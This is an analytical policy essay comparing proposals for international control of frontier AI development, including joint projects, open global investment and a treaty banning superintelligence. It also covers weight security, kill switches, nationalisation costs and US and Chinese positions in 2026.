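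Owning shares may also bring little control. In one of Bostrom's examples, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares carry 1,000. If the special shares made up 1 per cent of the total, their holders would cast 91 per cent of the votes. Alphabet and Meta already sell shares to the public while a few people hold the controlling stakes. A foreign investor in Anthropic would have lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026, like any other foreigner.

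One commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that the plan would reward founders and early investors for making the world more dangerous. Someone replied by suggesting taxing extreme gains more heavily. This would help, although most of the tax would go to the host country.

### What a single project could offer

If only one project could lawfully train models above a set limit, inspectors would have a few declared sites to watch, and anyone else's run above the limit would be a violation. A project without that exclusive right would add a site to watch without removing any. It could still train engineers who might later work for regulators, and give its members a model that no foreign government could switch off.

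A single project would also relieve the pressure to hurry. MacAskill wants it to pay for training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Frontier training has grown about fivefold a year, so a threefold advantage in computing would put the project about eight months ahead, and a tenfold advantage about seventeen. The project could spend those months testing a model instead of starting the next. The extra spending would also bring dangerous models sooner, but MacAskill would gladly accept that in exchange for more control over the pace.

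MacAskill's plan would reserve 10 per cent of the proceeds for other countries that keep the rules, with half divided equally between them and half by population. If almost every country qualified and the project made a trillion dollars a year, each would receive about 260 million dollars from the equal half and about six dollars per person from the other. The payments would be much larger relative to the economy of a small country such as Tuvalu than to India's.

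The best argument for a joint project is that it would limit what one government can do with the technology. Under MacAskill's plan, most founders would have to agree to decisions about deployment, so Germany and Japan would have had a say in an order like the one against Fable 5. Spain would not have been a founder, and its vote would have depended on how many shares it had bought.

### Leaks, concentrated power and delay

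Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from all over the world, some perhaps under diplomatic protection, could keep its secrets. Urenco's loss of its centrifuge designs supports his view. So does the Manhattan Project, which had only two foreign partners but still lost secrets to the Soviet Union through Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist.

However, a country can join a project without sending anyone into its laboratories. MAGIC would admit every willing state but few researchers, who would work in separate groups on computers cut off from the internet and could go to prison for disclosing secrets. Existing companies are not very secure either. Belfield wrote in 2024 that none of them met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, while stopping a determined state would take the fourth or fifth. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10 per cent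 chance of losing a frontier model in a given year. The chance that at least one of them loses a model is 41 per cent, so a single project would be safer unless its own annual risk were higher than 41 per cent. The advantage would shrink if the project gave finished models to licensed companies in every member country, an option Belfield considers.

The objection that a single project would concentrate power is harder to answer. Belfield points out that rising costs have already left only four or five companies able to compete, but going from four developers to one would still be a big change, because competitors can expose each other's mistakes and hire each other's critics. MacAskill would forbid the project to build an AI loyal to any one country or person, and he expects governments that distrust one another to insist on checks. These measures may well stop one member from taking over,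 but they would do less about errors that all the members have reasons to ignore, and there would be few outside experts to point those errors out. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative to a single site. The network would keep some independent judgement but be less secure.

Delay matters more for some designs than others. Forethought records that Intelsat's founders negotiated from August 1962 until 1964, although they were few and the United States led them. At the recent rate, frontier training grows 25-fold in two years. A CERN for AI without an exclusive right to frontier training would have to keep up with that growth or become irrelevant. MAGIC could move slowly once its ban was in force, because nobody else could lawfully overtake it. MacAskill proposes to save time by hiring existing companies and letting the United States settle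 ordinary matters alone, but this would give the other members less say.

### A coalition without China

The closest competition in AI is between American companies, and merging their largest training runs would ease it even if China stayed out. But competition between the United States and China might get worse. Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable because of espionage, and would keep denying China the best chips.

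MacAskill argues that China would still find an allied project less frightening than an American one. An American president could not easily plan a surprise attack in secret if several governments and companies had to go along with it, and the project could show China edited results of its safety tests. The point about surprise is a good one, but every other founder on MacAskill's list is an American ally or close security partner, so China might see the project as a richer American one.

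MacAskill would let China buy shares later. If it did not, it could remain "in good standing" by giving up training runs above the limit. In return it would get restricted access to the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI against its sovereignty. Poorer countries might accept that offer, but China would be exchanging its own programme for a service that its main rival controls, much as the Soviet Union would have done in 1946. The penalty for refusing is exclusion from trade in AI, and China is already excluded from some of that trade.

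Bostrom's plan would let China own up to 20 per cent of a leading American company. Under current American law, however, a government committee can block foreign investments or deny the investors voting rights and access to information. Only MAGIC treats China as a possible co-founder, and it suggests Singapore as a site because Singapore has good relations with both China and the United States.

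### A ban that needs no operator

Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote MAGIC, now runs the campaign group ControlAI and argues for a treaty that would not create an international developer. In the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026, Miotti called for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people and able to act without them. Miotti argues that nobody knows how to control such a system and that research on control is falling further behind. Even if one scientist solved the problem, Miotti says, nothing would stop another company or country from going ahead without the solution. Miotti therefore wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and negotiate a treaty, which members would enforce with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. Miotti repeated the call in September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While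 We Still Can* (2026).

A ban avoids several of the difficulties above, because there is no project to host, no profits to divide and no operator to supervise. A forbidden run is also a clearer danger signal than under a monopoly, because no one has a lawful reason to carry one out. And a country that left the treaty would find no finished superintelligence to seize.

Finding a secret data centre would be just as hard, though. Governments would also have to define the ban by something measurable, such as training runs above a certain size, because nobody can test whether a model is superintelligent before it exists. That definition would include some harmless models. Inspectors who did no frontier research themselves might also fail to recognise a new method, as Lilienthal's board would have argued.

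Persuasion's *the misguided panic about superintelligence* disputed the danger, calling runaway AI a trope of science fiction, though it agreed that AI needs regulation. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, argued that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. That is true of governments that believe the technology would be uncontrollable, but a government that expects to keep control, and thinks its rival would too, has a strong reason to build it first. A ban therefore needs more agreement about the danger than a joint project, which a government can join for the profits alone.

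Some people also worry about giving governments so much power. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answers that states have banned chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. The comparison is fair for the ban itself, but enforcing an AI ban would mean watching smaller and smaller groups of chips as algorithms improve, which chemical inspectors have never had to do.

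The idea has some political support. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that US Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and direct the government to work with other countries against it. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) called more narrowly for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially self-improving AI, and for companies to need a national licence before developing or releasing a model.

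### Who holds the chips

Belfield would put the data centres in the United States. MacAskill would put half there and half in other founding countries, similar to how the United Nations commission proposed distributing nuclear plants in 1947.

Spreading the project's sites across countries protects the next model better than the current one. Suppose the project has a million chips and the United States seizes the half on its territory. Training a successor on that half would take about twice as long. But the finished model is a file, which the United States could copy and run immediately on the seized chips and on private American ones. Spreading works better for plutonium, because a state that seizes one store gets only the material in it, while a single copy of the weights is the whole model. The founders could restore some balance by each keeping a full copy, but a thief could then steal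 the model from any of nine places.

MacAskill proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require the agreement of six of the nine. This would protect a model in storage. But the model has to be unlocked inside the chips that run it before it can answer questions, and the host has physical possession of those chips.

MacAskill's plan also gives the founders kill switches. If each founder could use them alone, a single country such as New Zealand could stop the whole project. If six had to agree, the host might have time to disconnect the switches. Bostrom suggests a better version, in which a data centre keeps running only while enough countries send it coded messages, so the partners can stop it by withholding them. Both versions depend on unproven hardware, and neither affects a copy of the AI that is already outside the data centre.

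Legal protection is no more certain. During the war Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue afterwards, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946. Congress can override even a ratified treaty with a later law, and the other parties then have no remedy in American courts. Bostrom trusts property rights more because the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners, including foreigners, when it takes their property.

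His own example shows the limits of compensation. The United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in the 1870s, in breach of a treaty, and the Supreme Court awarded them about 100 million dollars in 1980. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. A country that lost its share of the world's most capable AI might also find compensation a century later inadequate.

### Buying out the companies

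In 1946 the American government already owned the country's dangerous plants, whereas AI data centres belong to private companies. Belfield estimates that buying the leading firms at market prices would cost trillions of dollars. Taking them without payment would meet fierce resistance in the courts and in Congress. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', but Belfield thinks a project would need the companies' willing help and should let them profit.

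Contracts are as much of an obstacle as buildings. Fortune reported that Anthropic disclosed about 895 billion dollars in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in its November 2026 securities filing. A project that took over Anthropic's work would have to honour those contracts or pay to leave them. If it honoured them and divided the cost in proportion to the shareholdings in MacAskill's plan, the United States would owe about 465 billion dollars for Anthropic alone, and the other eight founders would owe about 134 billion, or 17 billion each on average. Later members would have to pay most of the rest.

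The figure overstates what a ban on outside training would cost, because Anthropic could keep using much of that capacity to run existing models for customers. A government that banned only the largest training runs would probably not have to pay for the data centres, since their owners would keep them and could still earn money from them. Banning other people's training is therefore a much cheaper way to create an exclusive right than buying their equipment.

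Companies and their investors would still fight it. Bostrom counts influential shareholders' opposition to any seizure as an advantage of open global investment, but those shareholders would also have a reason to oppose strict safety rules. A commenter on his paper made this point about Anthropic's investors, who would lose money if they successfully campaigned for regulation that hurt the company.

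### Official positions in late 2026

The American government opposes any international control of AI. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt at a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

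At home he has relied on industry promises. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord that calls for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits and a board committee. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* notes that the accord creates no enforceable duties.

China supports international cooperation on AI in a form that would leave its own programme alone. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that in July China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 28 other countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape the rules from outside the UN system. The Shanghai government's summary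 of the founding agreement, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), gives the organization's aims as cooperation, governance and orderly development, and does not list shared models or data centres. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping used the occasion to call for human control of AI and to criticise countries that stretch the idea of national security. The criticism was presumably about American limits on chips.

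In September, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls it a dialogue on "super intelligence" only because Trump dislikes the word "artificial".

In November Trump and Xi also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. No written statement mentions this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor it. Both leaders apparently accepted a principle about their own armed forces. Letting an international body hold the weights of a model those forces use, or decide when they may use it, would be a far greater concession, and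 neither leader has hinted at it. Trager sees little hope at present even for a binding treaty between the two countries on the pace of AI development.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants more than either government but has not proposed joint ownership. In September he called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks and for the leading countries to share what they learn about new dangers. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reported that he also urged the United States and China to talk as the Cold War rivals had done. According to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*, he has argued that national measures are not enough because the risks cross borders. The next day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better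 reporting of incidents.

MacAskill expects governments to reconsider if they become convinced that AGI is close. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could then threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, and the United States might prefer a project it mostly controls to a dispute with its suppliers. This is possible, but a government convinced that AGI was close would also have more to gain by building it alone, or by seizing a joint project just before it succeeded.
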